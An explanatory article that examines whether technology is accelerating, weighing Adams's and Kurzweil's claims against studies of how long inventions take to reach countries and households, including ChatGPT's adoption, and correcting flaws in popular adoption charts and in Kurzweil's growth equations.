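# Will technological progress keep accelerating? The dispute over ever shorter times from invention to use

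## What does it mean to say that technology is speeding up?

Accelerating technological change is the idea that technology advances faster in each period than in the one before. Its supporters cite as evidence that new devices and methods seem to appear at ever shorter intervals and to pass from invention into common use sooner than their predecessors did. Some expect these intervals to shrink to months, days or almost nothing. The best known of them is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, whose "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next. Historians, economists and physicists have disputed both the historical evidence and the forecast.

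In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the power the world drew from coal. By his rough figures, that power doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the growth came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal at the end of the period as at the start. By the same figures, coal tonnage alone doubled only every 14 or 15 years. Adams also tried the ten-year rate on ocean steamers. Starting from a ship of 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving every decade gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no such series for the eighteenth century and assumed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years.

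Adams later tried to date the end of the process. In an essay of January 1909, collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided history into phases, each as long as the square root of the one before, in years. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years is followed by a Mechanical Phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900, then an Electric Phase of about seventeen and an Ethereal Phase of about four, and human thought reaches "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, the end would come in about 2025. Both dates have passed, and the arithmetic was unsound because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Calculated in months, the Electric Phase would last five years instead of seventeen, since 300 years is 3,600 months and the square root of 3,600 is 60.

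The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about technical progress that was always accelerating and seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite value. Ulam's remark is a single sentence with no date, measurement or argument. The wording is Ulam's, although Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, presented it as von Neumann's.

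### Past, future and instant

Saying that technology is speeding up may mean that progress has accelerated until now, that it will keep accelerating, or that it will become nearly instantaneous. Writers often move from one of these claims to the next, but accepting one does not require accepting the next.

Adams described people who accepted that progress had accelerated but did not expect it to keep accelerating. He wrote that John Stuart Mill and two generations after him expected a stationary period to follow the nineteenth century's explosion of new power. These beliefs are consistent, since acceleration can end. A skydiver accelerates for the first several seconds and then falls at a steady speed, which someone who knew nothing about air resistance could not predict from the early seconds. Progress can also continue after acceleration ends, just as the skydiver keeps falling fast. Adams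 himself left the matter open, writing that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

One can also expect acceleration to continue without expecting growth to become infinite. This is Kurzweil's stated position. He uses "singularity" for a time when change is so fast that unaided people cannot follow it, and grants that mathematically there is no rupture and that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) identifies three elements in the careful versions of the singularity idea, namely acceleration, a break in history, and intelligence far above the human level. In Eden's account, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and the higher intelligence but rejects the break. Chaisson sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank the coming step above earlier increases in complexity.

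Near-instant discovery would not necessarily bring near-instant change in how people live. In an essay on AI as a "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI systems that improve AI methods might speed up progress in those methods without limit. They still expect the economic effects to take decades, because firms and institutions would have to change before they could use the results.

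### From invention to diffusion

An invention is the first working form of a device, method or idea. Implementation is its first practical use or sale. Economists and historians more often call this innovation. Diffusion is the spread of the implemented technology through a population, an industry or the world.

Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, traced the sequence to a dispute among anthropologists, who had noticed similar tools and customs in societies far apart. Some thought each society had invented them independently, while others thought they had spread from a common source. The anthropologists eventually compromised on a sequence in which invention comes first and diffusion follows, and economists took up sequences of this kind in the late 1940s. One of the anthropologists, Bronisław Malinowski, objected that practices never simply spread, because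 people who adopt a foreign practice always rework it.

The history of electric power supports Malinowski. Michael Faraday built a working generator in 1831, and Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. That makes 51 years from invention to implementation if the technology is public electricity supply. Electroplaters and a few lighthouses had used generators earlier, so the interval for the generator itself is shorter. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on the economic historian Paul David, who found that the gains in productivity took nearly 40 more years to appear. Factory owners at first found little advantage in electrification. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, reorganised the work, and hired and trained people differently, so much of what looks like diffusion was a second round of invention within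 the factories.

Writers in the dispute measure different parts of the time from a technology's invention to its widespread use. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Comin and Hobijn measured the adoption lag, the time from an invention to its first use in a given country. It averaged 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. A later working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, put the average at 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. Neither figure includes the time a technology then took to become common. A country may get its first telephones early and still have very few fifty years later, so Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), separately estimated how intensively each country used a technology after it arrived.

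Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on the time between the first products and a changed economy. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil measures the time between one "paradigm shift" and the next, where a paradigm is a general approach to a problem, such as building computers from ever smaller transistors. That interval runs from one invention to the next and need not involve users. Adams's coal figures measure how much power people were using, not the time between invention and use.

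These intervals can move in opposite directions. A program can reach every country on the day of its release, which cuts the adoption lag to zero, but offices may still need decades to reorganise around it. New approaches could also follow one another faster while each took longer to spread. Evidence that one interval has shrunk therefore doesn't show that the others have. The choice of inventions also affects the average lag. The historian Edgerton (2008) complained in *Invention* that historians have written up only some of the technologies that later succeeded. An average drawn from such histories leaves out every invention that nobody used.

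### Four kinds of growth

Suppose some measure of technology, such as the power available to each worker, equals 1 in year 0. Here is how it changes under four rules.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 4 | 20 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 60 | 8 | 1,097 | none | 7.5 |
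| 100 | 32 | 29 trillion | none | 24 |
| 200 | 1,024 | a number of 445 digits | none | 91 |

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage. At about 3.5 per cent a year, a quantity doubles every 20 years, so after a century it has doubled five times and is 32 times as large. Much confusion arises because an economist would call this steady growth, while Kurzweil uses "accelerating" and "exponentially growing" as synonyms. Both usages are defensible, because the amount added each year increases while the percentage stays the same.

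In double exponential growth, the percentage rate itself grows exponentially. The column in the table starts at the same rate of about 3.5 per cent, which doubles every 20 years, to about 7 per cent and then 14. The quantity takes 15 years to double the first time, 10 the second and a little over 7 the third, and its hundredth doubling takes between three and four months. The values soon become absurdly large for anything physical, but they are finite at every date.

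In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself. If the rate is 2.5 per cent a year when the quantity is 1, it is 5 per cent when the quantity is 2 and 10 per cent when it is 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes 20 years, the next 10, then 5, 2.5 and so on, so the total stays below 40 years however many doublings are added. The quantity in year t is 40/(40 − t), a formula that divides by zero at year 40 and gives meaningless negative numbers after that. The "doomsday" equation of 1960, a forecast of world population, has this form.

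Doubling times get shorter in both hyperbolic and double exponential growth, but only hyperbolic growth has an end date, because its doubling times shrink faster. They shrink roughly like the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, a sum that never exceeds 2. In double exponential growth they shrink roughly like the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number. Adams's phases shrink more slowly still. If he had kept taking square roots after the Ethereal Phase, the next phases would have lasted 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years. No phase would ever have been shorter than a year, so the sequence would have had no end date.

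The same point applies to Kurzweil's statement that paradigm-shift times are halving every decade. Suppose a shift takes four years today. If the time halves every decade, a shift will take two years a decade from now and about a day and a half after a century, but never zero. If the time instead halved with every shift, successive shifts would take four years, two, one and so on, and infinitely many would fit into the next eight years. Kurzweil's statement is about decades, so misreading it as halving with every shift turns a claim of fast change into one of instantaneous change without any new evidence.

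An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts like an exponential and then bends towards a ceiling. Its percentage growth rate falls as it rises, so that at a tenth of the ceiling the rate is a tenth lower than it was at the outset. In the table, the S-curve has reached 3.9 after 40 years and the exponential 4, and their growth rates at that date are about 3.4 and 3.5 per cent. Few historical series are accurate enough to show such a gap. Those 40 years would not reveal the height of the ceiling either, since a ceiling of 1,000 would give 3.99. The curves diverge visibly only later, and by year 200 the exponential is more than ten times higher. A smooth exponential record therefore does not prove that there is no ceiling. Equally, a critic who says that every exponential is really an S-curve cannot date the bend from the early data, and has to know what sets the limit.

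### Additions and doublings

Even plain exponential growth produces shrinking intervals if one measures the time needed to add each unit. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 20 years takes 20 years to grow from 1 to 2, just under 12 to grow from 2 to 3, and a little over 8 to grow from 3 to 4. By the end of a century, growing from 31 to 32 takes 11 months, even though the doubling time is still 20 years.

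Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that it had taken ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for a thousand dollars of computer, and that the industry was now adding another million every day. Any quantity that doubles at a constant rate for long enough will produce a similar contrast. Growth itself is speeding up only if the doubling time is getting shorter. Kurzweil offers some evidence of this for computing too, putting the doubling time at three years in the early twentieth century and one year by its end.

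Most technology has no measure of progress as clear as instructions per second, so people use lists of milestones instead, from sharp stone edges, fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web. The gaps between entries get shorter towards the present, but the list alone doesn't show how much progress each entry represents. If each is an equal addition, growth at a constant percentage rate could explain the pattern, but if each is a doubling, the growth rate itself has risen enormously.

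## Has the time between an invention and its use become shorter?

Lists of milestones record when inventions appeared, not how long people took to use them. Writers who believe this delay has shortened usually cite old figures for household appliances, Kurzweil's chart of how soon a quarter of Americans used each technology, or a chart of how soon various media gained 50 million users. Economists and marketing researchers have since measured the delay in much larger samples, with mixed results.

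### The popular figures

In *Future Shock*, the American writer Alvin Toffler (1970) described innovation as a cycle of idea, practical use and diffusion, and argued that technologies were passing through it much faster than before. His appliance figures come from Robert B. Young of the Stanford Research Institute, who measured the time from an appliance's first sale in the United States to its peak production. Appliances introduced before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner, the electric range and the refrigerator, took an average of 34 years. Those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as the television, the electric frying pan and the combined washer-dryer, took eight years.

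Peak production is a poor measure of how quickly a product came into use, because a fad that sells well for three years and then disappears seems faster than a product whose sales grow for decades. *Future Shock* also came out in 1970, so Young could have found a peak at most eleven years after introduction for an appliance from 1959, but up to sixty years after for one from 1910. If sales of some newer appliances were still rising, the eight-year average was too low. The older group also had to sell during the Depression and the Second World War.

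Toffler relies mostly on examples to show that the time between idea and use has shortened. An inventor patented a typewriter in England in 1714, but typewriters did not go on sale for another century and a half. A machine of 1836 could mow, thresh and bag grain, yet no company marketed such a combine until the 1930s. Toffler also cites Frank Lynn, who studied twenty major innovations, including frozen food, antibiotics and integrated circuits. Lynn found that the average time from scientific discovery to useful product had fallen by more than 60 per cent since the start of the century. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on which ones a writer picks. The telephone would be a counterexample. Hannemyr (2003) recounts in *The Internet as Hyperbole* that Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated a working device in March 1876 and sold the first two telephones 13 months later, in April 1877.

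Kurzweil's chart measures how long it took for a quarter of the American population to use a technology. DeSilver (2014), in *Chart of the Week*, presented a version of it for the Pew Research Center to illustrate ever more rapid adoption. Kurzweil has put the telephone's time at half a century and the Web's at seven years. Market Realist's *Tech Adoption Rates Have Reached Dizzying Heights* (2015), an article for investors, uses the same threshold but gives the telephone only 35 years. Hannemyr's counts support the lower figure. The first exchange on which subscribers could call each other opened in 1878. Thirty years later the telephone had 19 million American users, and after 35 years it had 32 million, in a country of just under 100 million people. Even at 35 years, the telephone took five times as long as the Web.

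The choice of start date can affect the result more than the count of users does. Oliver Lodge demonstrated a wireless telegraph in 1894, but the first commercial radio station in the United States did not begin broadcasting until November 1920. By Hannemyr's figures, radio reached a quarter of Americans in about 1927, 33 years after Lodge's demonstration but only seven years after the first broadcasts. Kurzweil also gives seven years for the Web. The internet's start date is just as uncertain. The ARPAnet, the research network that grew into the internet, began operating in 1969, roughly thirty years before a quarter of Americans were online, and companies began selling access to the public in 1989. A chart that dates radio from its laboratory demonstration and the internet from its first sale to the public will therefore show a large acceleration. Most of that acceleration disappears if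 both are dated from the laboratory, or both from the first public service.

The most popular chart compares how long technologies took to reach 50 million users. *Technological progress is as messy as Darwinian evolution* (2019), in The Spectator, gave the usual figures of 75 years for the telephone, 38 for radio, 13 for television and four for the Web. Hannemyr traced the last three to a 1997 report by the bank Morgan Stanley, which the US Department of Commerce reworked in April 1998. The bank's graph showed about 50 million Americans, or 28 per cent of the population, using radio in 1960. Yet the Heinl Radio Business Letter had reported in *82% of U.S. Families Own Radio, Survey Shows* (1938) that 82 per cent of American families owned a radio in January 1938. The graph also showed the internet starting from almost nothing in about 1994, when more than six million Americans were already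 online. The Commerce Department based its own four-year figure on internet users worldwide, although the radio and television figures were American.

Hannemyr then counted American users again, starting from the year when, in Hannemyr's judgement, people had settled on what each technology was for. Those years were 1878 for the telephone, 1920 for radio, 1945 for television and 1989 for the internet. Ten years later radio had 56 million users, television 80 million and the internet 79 million. Only the telephone was slow, taking about 43 years to reach 50 million. A fixed number of users is also easier for later technologies to reach, because the population has grown. Smith (2013), in *Brand Marketing And The Illusion Of Faster*, converted the totals into shares of the population and found that radio had reached about 45 per cent of Americans after ten years, and the internet 28 per cent.

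The recount is rough. Hannemyr multiplied the number of connected households by the average household size, which counts everyone in a connected home as an internet user, including small children. Other researchers might also choose earlier start dates for radio and television, since inventors had experimented with both for decades. But the bank's graph started radio in 1922 and television in 1950, later than Hannemyr did, so its main error was in the number of users.

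More recent versions of the chart add online services. The Spectator lists Facebook at two years and Pokémon Go, a phone game, at 19 days, but points out that these are not like-for-like comparisons. People installed the game in minutes, at no cost, on phones they already owned, while early television sets were very expensive. A critique of adoption charts on the blog Statistical Modeling (2012) similarly notes that no household could use electricity until somebody had built the network to supply it. Pokémon Go likewise depended on phones and mobile networks that had taken decades to spread.

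### Adoption lags across countries

Records rarely show exactly when a technology first reached a country. Comin and Hobijn, who found an average adoption lag of 45 years, inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then at a steadier rate. If steamship use is still climbing steeply in one country but has flattened out in another, and differences in income do not explain this, the country where it is still climbing probably started later. Comin and Hobijn date steam and motor ships from a patent of 1788 and estimate that they arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

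Newer technologies came into use sooner after their invention. In the working-paper version of the study, the average lag fell by 4.3 years for every decade by which a technology was newer. The rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the trend is older than the computer. The economists added that it could not go on forever. The personal computer, which dates from 1973, took 14 years to reach the average country. If the lag kept falling by 4.3 years a decade from there, it would reach zero for inventions of about 2006 and then turn negative, which is impossible.

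Later studies fit a percentage decline instead, which never reaches zero. The most recent is *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper that covers 31 technologies. Some of its estimates are below, with the average arrival date they imply.

| Technology | Clock starts | Average lag in years | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 117 | 1896 |
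| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 1907 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1927 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 1924 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 | 1957 |
| Solar cells | 1954 | 56 | 2010 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 2010 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 1987 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1989 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 2011 |

Across the whole sample, the lag between invention and use falls by about 1.1 per cent with each later year of invention, so it halves roughly every 62 years. If that trend continued, an invention of 2026 would take about eight years to reach a typical country, and the lag would not fall to one month until the 2430s.

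The same paper finds a much faster decline, of 5.7 per cent a year, among technologies from after 1990. If that trend continued, the lag would fall to a month in the 2070s. But the trend rests on only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, which are successive versions of one system. The paper also measures their lags from commercial launch, whereas it measures the lag for solar cells from a laboratory device and for electric cars from a prototype. Measuring 4G from a prototype would give a longer lag. The paper's summary figure for this period is also doubtful. The abstract gives a lag of 15 years after 2000, but the estimates for the only two technologies that recent, 3G and 4G, are seven years and two.

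Older technologies have also had more time to arrive late. Steamships could reach Nigeria 171 years after the patent, but the data end in 2023, so the longest lag they can show for 4G is 14 years. Looking only at rich countries helps to check for this bias, because they have adopted almost everything in the sample. Their lags have also fallen, but by only about 0.7 per cent a year, a rate at which a lag takes about a century to halve. In developing countries the rate is 1.2 per cent. None of these estimates is very exact. The method gave plausible and precise results for only 57 per cent of country-technology pairs, and some of those results still put a technology's arrival a few years before its invention.

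In Comin and Mestieri's data on 25 technologies, poorer countries narrowed the gap with richer ones in how soon technologies arrived, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries, and the gap was wider for newer technologies. The economists calculated that the changes in arrival times and intensity of use together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000.

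The total time from invention to common use may even have become longer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) bases this possibility on an earlier survey by the same two economists, in which technologies reached new countries sooner but may have taken longer to spread widely through the population. The paper also estimates how many years pass before average world income catches up with a given level of American income, as a rough guide to when the typical person can use the technology of the day. That lag has fallen only from the high sixties to the low sixties.

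Mobile networks again look like an exception. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* puts the intensity of 4G in developing countries at 135 per cent of the level in advanced economies. However, the figure is based on the number of people within reach of a 4G signal, some of whom may not have a phone that can use it.

Medical examples show why lags are hard to compare across centuries. Hannemyr cites a delay of 194 years between 1601, by which time an experiment had established that citrus fruit prevents scurvy, and 1795, when the British Navy adopted it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* reports an average adoption lag of 14 years for kidney transplants and 19 for liver transplants. The scurvy figure covers the time from a discovery to its first regular use by one navy, whereas the transplant figures start when the operations were already available, in 1954 and 1963, and measure how long other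 countries took to follow. The transplant figures also leave out the research that made the operations possible and cover no more than 24 countries. The contrast between 194 years and 14 therefore doesn't show that medical discoveries now reach patients faster.

### Household products

Even for ordinary consumer goods, researchers disagree about which year to count from. *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?* (Sood and Van den Bulte, 2016) mentions three studies whose dates for the American launch of the microwave oven differ by as much as 11 years. Many researchers start with the first year for which they have sales data. If the product had already been on sale for some time, this makes its diffusion look faster than it was.

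*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) avoided the problem by not measuring from a product's launch. It followed 31 electrical products in American homes between 1923 and 1996, estimated the highest share of homes each would ever reach, and measured the time each took to go from 10 to 90 per cent of that share. For a product with a ceiling of 80 per cent of homes, that meant the time from 8 to 72 per cent. The rise took 13.8 years for a product that reached 5 per cent of homes in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that did so in 1980.

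Van den Bulte found that unemployment, demographic change, rising purchasing power and the type of product explained almost all the differences in speed. No upward trend remained after the study had allowed for these factors. Families did get new products sooner, but this speed-up may not continue. If households bought faster because they had become richer, it will continue only while incomes rise. If later products happened to be of kinds that spread quickly, it will depend on what inventors produce in future.

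Products that needed a lot of infrastructure, such as radio, television and mobile phones, spread faster than others once they had reached 5 per cent of homes. This result seems at first to contradict the complaint about electricity, but both are probably right, because building the network delays the start, and much of it is in place by the time 5 per cent of homes have the product.

Other researchers found less acceleration or none. Sood and Van den Bulte cite several studies with mixed or negative results. One of them, by Bayus (1992), found no relation between the year a home appliance was introduced and how fast it spread. Hartman, Mallick and Talukdar (2012), in *Investigating international new product diffusion speed*, followed four products across 31 countries and found no uniform acceleration. During a period that included two American recessions and the stock-market crash of 1987,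 consumers became less inclined to adopt new products. *Does new product growth accelerate across technology generations?* (2010) separates the time before sales take off from the growth that follows. Later generations of a technology took off sooner but did not then spread faster.

Sood and Van den Bulte used 848 records of 15 products in 86 countries from 1977 to 2010, and measured time from when 1 per cent of a country's households owned the product. Diffusion accelerated, and the time to reach half of all households fell more clearly than the time to reach a tenth. But the gap between rich and poor countries widened for the time to reach half of households, and stayed about the same for the time to reach a tenth. Income growth was associated with faster diffusion of electronics and telecommunications, but not of home appliances.

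This is better evidence for acceleration than the popular charts because it uses the same start and end points for every product. But it covers only 33 years and 15 products, and the result for appliances suggests speed does not rise everywhere as people get richer.

### Radio, video recorders and high-definition television

Radio is the strongest counterexample to the claim that diffusion has accelerated steadily. The trade magazine Radio Today put the number of American homes with a radio at 60,000 in 1922, one million in 1923 and 2.5 million in 1924. According to a table in The Pietist Schoolman's blog post *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), radio took five years to go from 10 to 50 per cent of American homes. The mobile phone took six, from 1994 to 2000. The dishwasher, which reached 10 per cent only in 1963, took 33 years, about as long as the telephone.

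The video cassette recorder spread faster than any other product in the same table, going from 10 to 50 per cent of homes in two years. But *Diffusion of New Technologies*, a post on the website synthesis, dates its invention to 1952 and notes that few people owned one until the late 1970s, when ownership soared. The recorder depended on integrated circuits, which had by then become far cheaper. The American writer Steven Johnson, in *Technological acceleration*, an extract from his book *Where Good Ideas Come From*, starts instead with Sony's research on a home machine in 1969. Sony shipped the first Betamax recorder seven years later, and by the mid-1980s the recorder had become a household necessity. The time to widespread use is therefore two years if counted from 10 per cent of homes, about 16 years from Sony's research, and more than 30 from the invention.

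Johnson also notes that colour television took ten years to go from the fringes to the mainstream, and that high-definition television took just as long about forty years later. From these and other cases Johnson derives a "10/10 rule", by which a new medium needs a decade of development and another decade to find a mass audience. The rule is loose. Johnson dates the development of AM radio to the first decade of the twentieth century and the first commercial station to 1920, which leaves ten years in neither stage. Johnson also gives no percentage in the extract at which a product becomes mainstream.

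The comparison of the two kinds of television is still informative, because by the time high definition arrived the public was richer and nearly everyone knew what a television was for. But someone with a working colour set had little reason to hurry. A product that replaces an adequate one may spread slowly even in a society that adopts other new things quickly, so the case is stronger evidence against the claim that every new product spreads faster than against the claim that new products spread faster on average.

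### A history of things in use

The British historian David Edgerton has a more basic objection to arguments based on the dates of inventions. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that histories of technology put too much weight on invention and first use, and should pay more attention to the things people actually use. A device may matter little for decades after its invention and become most important long after historians of invention have turned to newer devices.

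The tractor dates from the 1890s but reached the average country in the 1950s. Solar cells, electric cars and 4G networks have starting dates spread over 55 years, yet all three reached the average country around 2010. People who saw them arrive together might reasonably conclude that technology was speeding up, although inventors had built the first practical solar cell before most of its users were born.

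Technologies also continue to spread long after they stop being new. The share of American households with washing machines rose from 40 per cent in 1920 to only 75 per cent in 1990, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century's most disruptive technologies* (2015). Other technologies remain in use after a replacement has appeared. The Spectator reported in 2019 that compact discs had been Germany's most popular music format until the previous year, and that Germans still made nearly three-quarters of their financial transactions in cash.

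Edgerton's argument does not refute the studies of adoption lags, which also measure use and still find that newer technologies arrive sooner. It is a stronger objection to timelines of inventions, because the number of new devices can grow quickly even if the machines and habits of ordinary life change slowly.

### First use and depth of use in generative AI

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, reached its first users very quickly. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by mid-2023 it had roughly 500 million unique users a month, according to *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*. The United States' share of worldwide traffic fell from more than 70 per cent at launch to about 25 per cent a month later. The adoption lag, counted from the release, was therefore close to zero for many countries.

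As with Pokémon Go, people could try ChatGPT on devices and connections they already had. Here too, the time from invention to use depends on the start date. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design that ChatGPT relies on, in 2017, more than five years before the technology reached the public in this form.

A monthly total also does not measure how much each person uses the program. Someone who asks it one question counts the same as someone who works with it all day. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* compares the 500 million users with the global workforce, of which they would make up about 12.5 per cent. But many of them were students or people using the chatbot in their free time, so this is not the share of workers who used it in their jobs. Measuring depth of use would require data on how often people use it, for which tasks, and whether their employers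 have changed the way they work because of it.

Electric motors came into wide use decades after their first use. According to one synthesis, they took nearly two decades after their demonstration to reach a 5 per cent share in American manufacturing, and about another two decades to reach 50 per cent.

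## Why does Kurzweil expect acceleration to continue, and does his evidence show it?

The studies of adoption lags only describe a trend, but Kurzweil offers a reason for it to continue. In his 2001 essay, he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that both speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and Homo sapiens took only hundreds of thousands.

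Engineers use computers to design new computers, so a faster computer helps them design the next one sooner. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it. Kurzweil expects this spending to make the percentage rate of improvement itself rise.

Kurzweil accepts that progress in any single method follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. When engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes further and still keep the vacuum, they turned to transistors. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he adds that the pressure to find a replacement grows as the old method's limits become apparent. By his count, computing has had five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth.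 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. A chart of the whole sequence would then show one long exponential made of short S-curves.

Kurzweil expects acceleration to continue because technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions, which he calls "relatively unbounded". Critics often compare technology to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until the food runs out. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a limit, but he does not expect it to constrain technology in this century.

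The argument gets some of its appeal from experts' failed predictions. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes two cases from his 2005 book. Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Biochemists in 1990 doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years, because it would have taken thousands of years at the speed of the time. But if the speed doubles every year, twelve years are enough to do 4,095 years' work at the original speed (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2,048). The sceptics had assumed that the speed would stay constant, but it grew at a constant rate. Their mistake shows how badly people underestimate ordinary exponential growth, but it is not evidence that growth rates rise.

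The weakest step in Kurzweil's argument is the move from one paradigm to the next. Better tools and more money make engineers more likely to find a successor if one exists, but cannot guarantee that one does. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that anyone extending an exponential must check that paradigms to support it are available and will not saturate, and said this was why his 2005 book discusses future hardware and software at such length. This position is more modest than the one *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) attributes to his law, that the exponential trend proves the singularity inevitable. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) also complained that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had criticised the forecast while citing only the 2001 essay. On this account, the forecast for computing depends on what engineers know about particular successors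 to today's chips, and the law adds little to that knowledge.

### The equations

Kurzweil also gives a simple mathematical model. Let V be the power of computers per unit of cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the power of their computers:

V = C1 · W

dW/dt = C2 · V

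Here dW/dt is the amount of knowledge added per year, and C1 and C2 are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = k · W, where k is C1 times C2. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, so W = W0 · e^(kt), where W0 is the knowledge at the start. Because the growth rate is always k, using better tools to build better tools produces steady percentage growth in this model, and the doubling time never shortens.

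The shortening comes from money. If spending on computation grows as e^(gt), and knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending times computer power, the second equation becomes dW/dt = k · e^(gt) · W. The growth rate is now k · e^(gt), which rises exponentially, and the solution is a double exponential:

W = W0 · e^((k/g) · (e^(gt) − 1))

Kurzweil prints a different solution, V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca · Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), and its exponent grows only as the square of time. Growth rates of that kind rise by equal steps, such as 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent, instead of doubling repeatedly. The slip does not affect his forecasts, because the formula he fits to twentieth-century machines is a true double exponential:

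calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For $1,000, the formula gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, close to the figures Kurzweil reports from 49 machines. The formula also gives his forecast dates. He estimates the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and that of all human brains together at 2 × 10^26. By the formula, $1,000 buys the first capacity in 2023 and the second in 2049.

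But the model and the fitted formula disagree. In the formula, the growth rate rises by about 1.2 per cent a year and takes 57 years to double. In the model, the growth rate rises as fast as spending does, so to match the formula, spending on computation would have had to grow by only 1.2 per cent a year through the twentieth century. Kurzweil mentions in his essay that the money invested in high-technology share offerings grew more than a thousandfold in 25 years, or about 32 per cent a year. If spending on computation had risen by even 10 per cent a year, the doubling time in the model would have become more than ten thousand times shorter over the century, compared with 3.4 times shorter in the fitted formula. Most of the extra money must have bought much less progress than the model assumes.

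The model also depends heavily on its assumption of proportionality. If people gained knowledge at a rate proportional to the square root of computer power, knowledge would grow only as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative because he thinks independent innovations multiply each other's effects. But if computer power rose as the square of knowledge, growth would be hyperbolic and the model would reach infinity at a definite date. Exponential growth lies exactly between these cases, and the essay gives no measurement showing that technology grows exponentially.

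### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil makes a separate claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, which is his most famous number, and that the first 100 years of that progress will take only 25 calendar years. He reaches these totals by counting each decade at the rate reached by its end, so the first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the third as 80. If the rate rises continuously, the totals are smaller.

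| Progress, in years at the 2001 rate | Kurzweil's figure | Each decade at its final rate | Continuous doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 25 years | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Twenty-first century | about 20,000 | 20,460 | 14,800 |
| Twentieth century | about 25 | 20 | 14 |

If the rate of progress doubles continuously, a century of progress takes 30 years instead of the 25 Kurzweil gets with his shortcut. Under both methods, the twenty-first century still brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth. The shortcut is a minor fault compared with the lack of evidence for the doubling.

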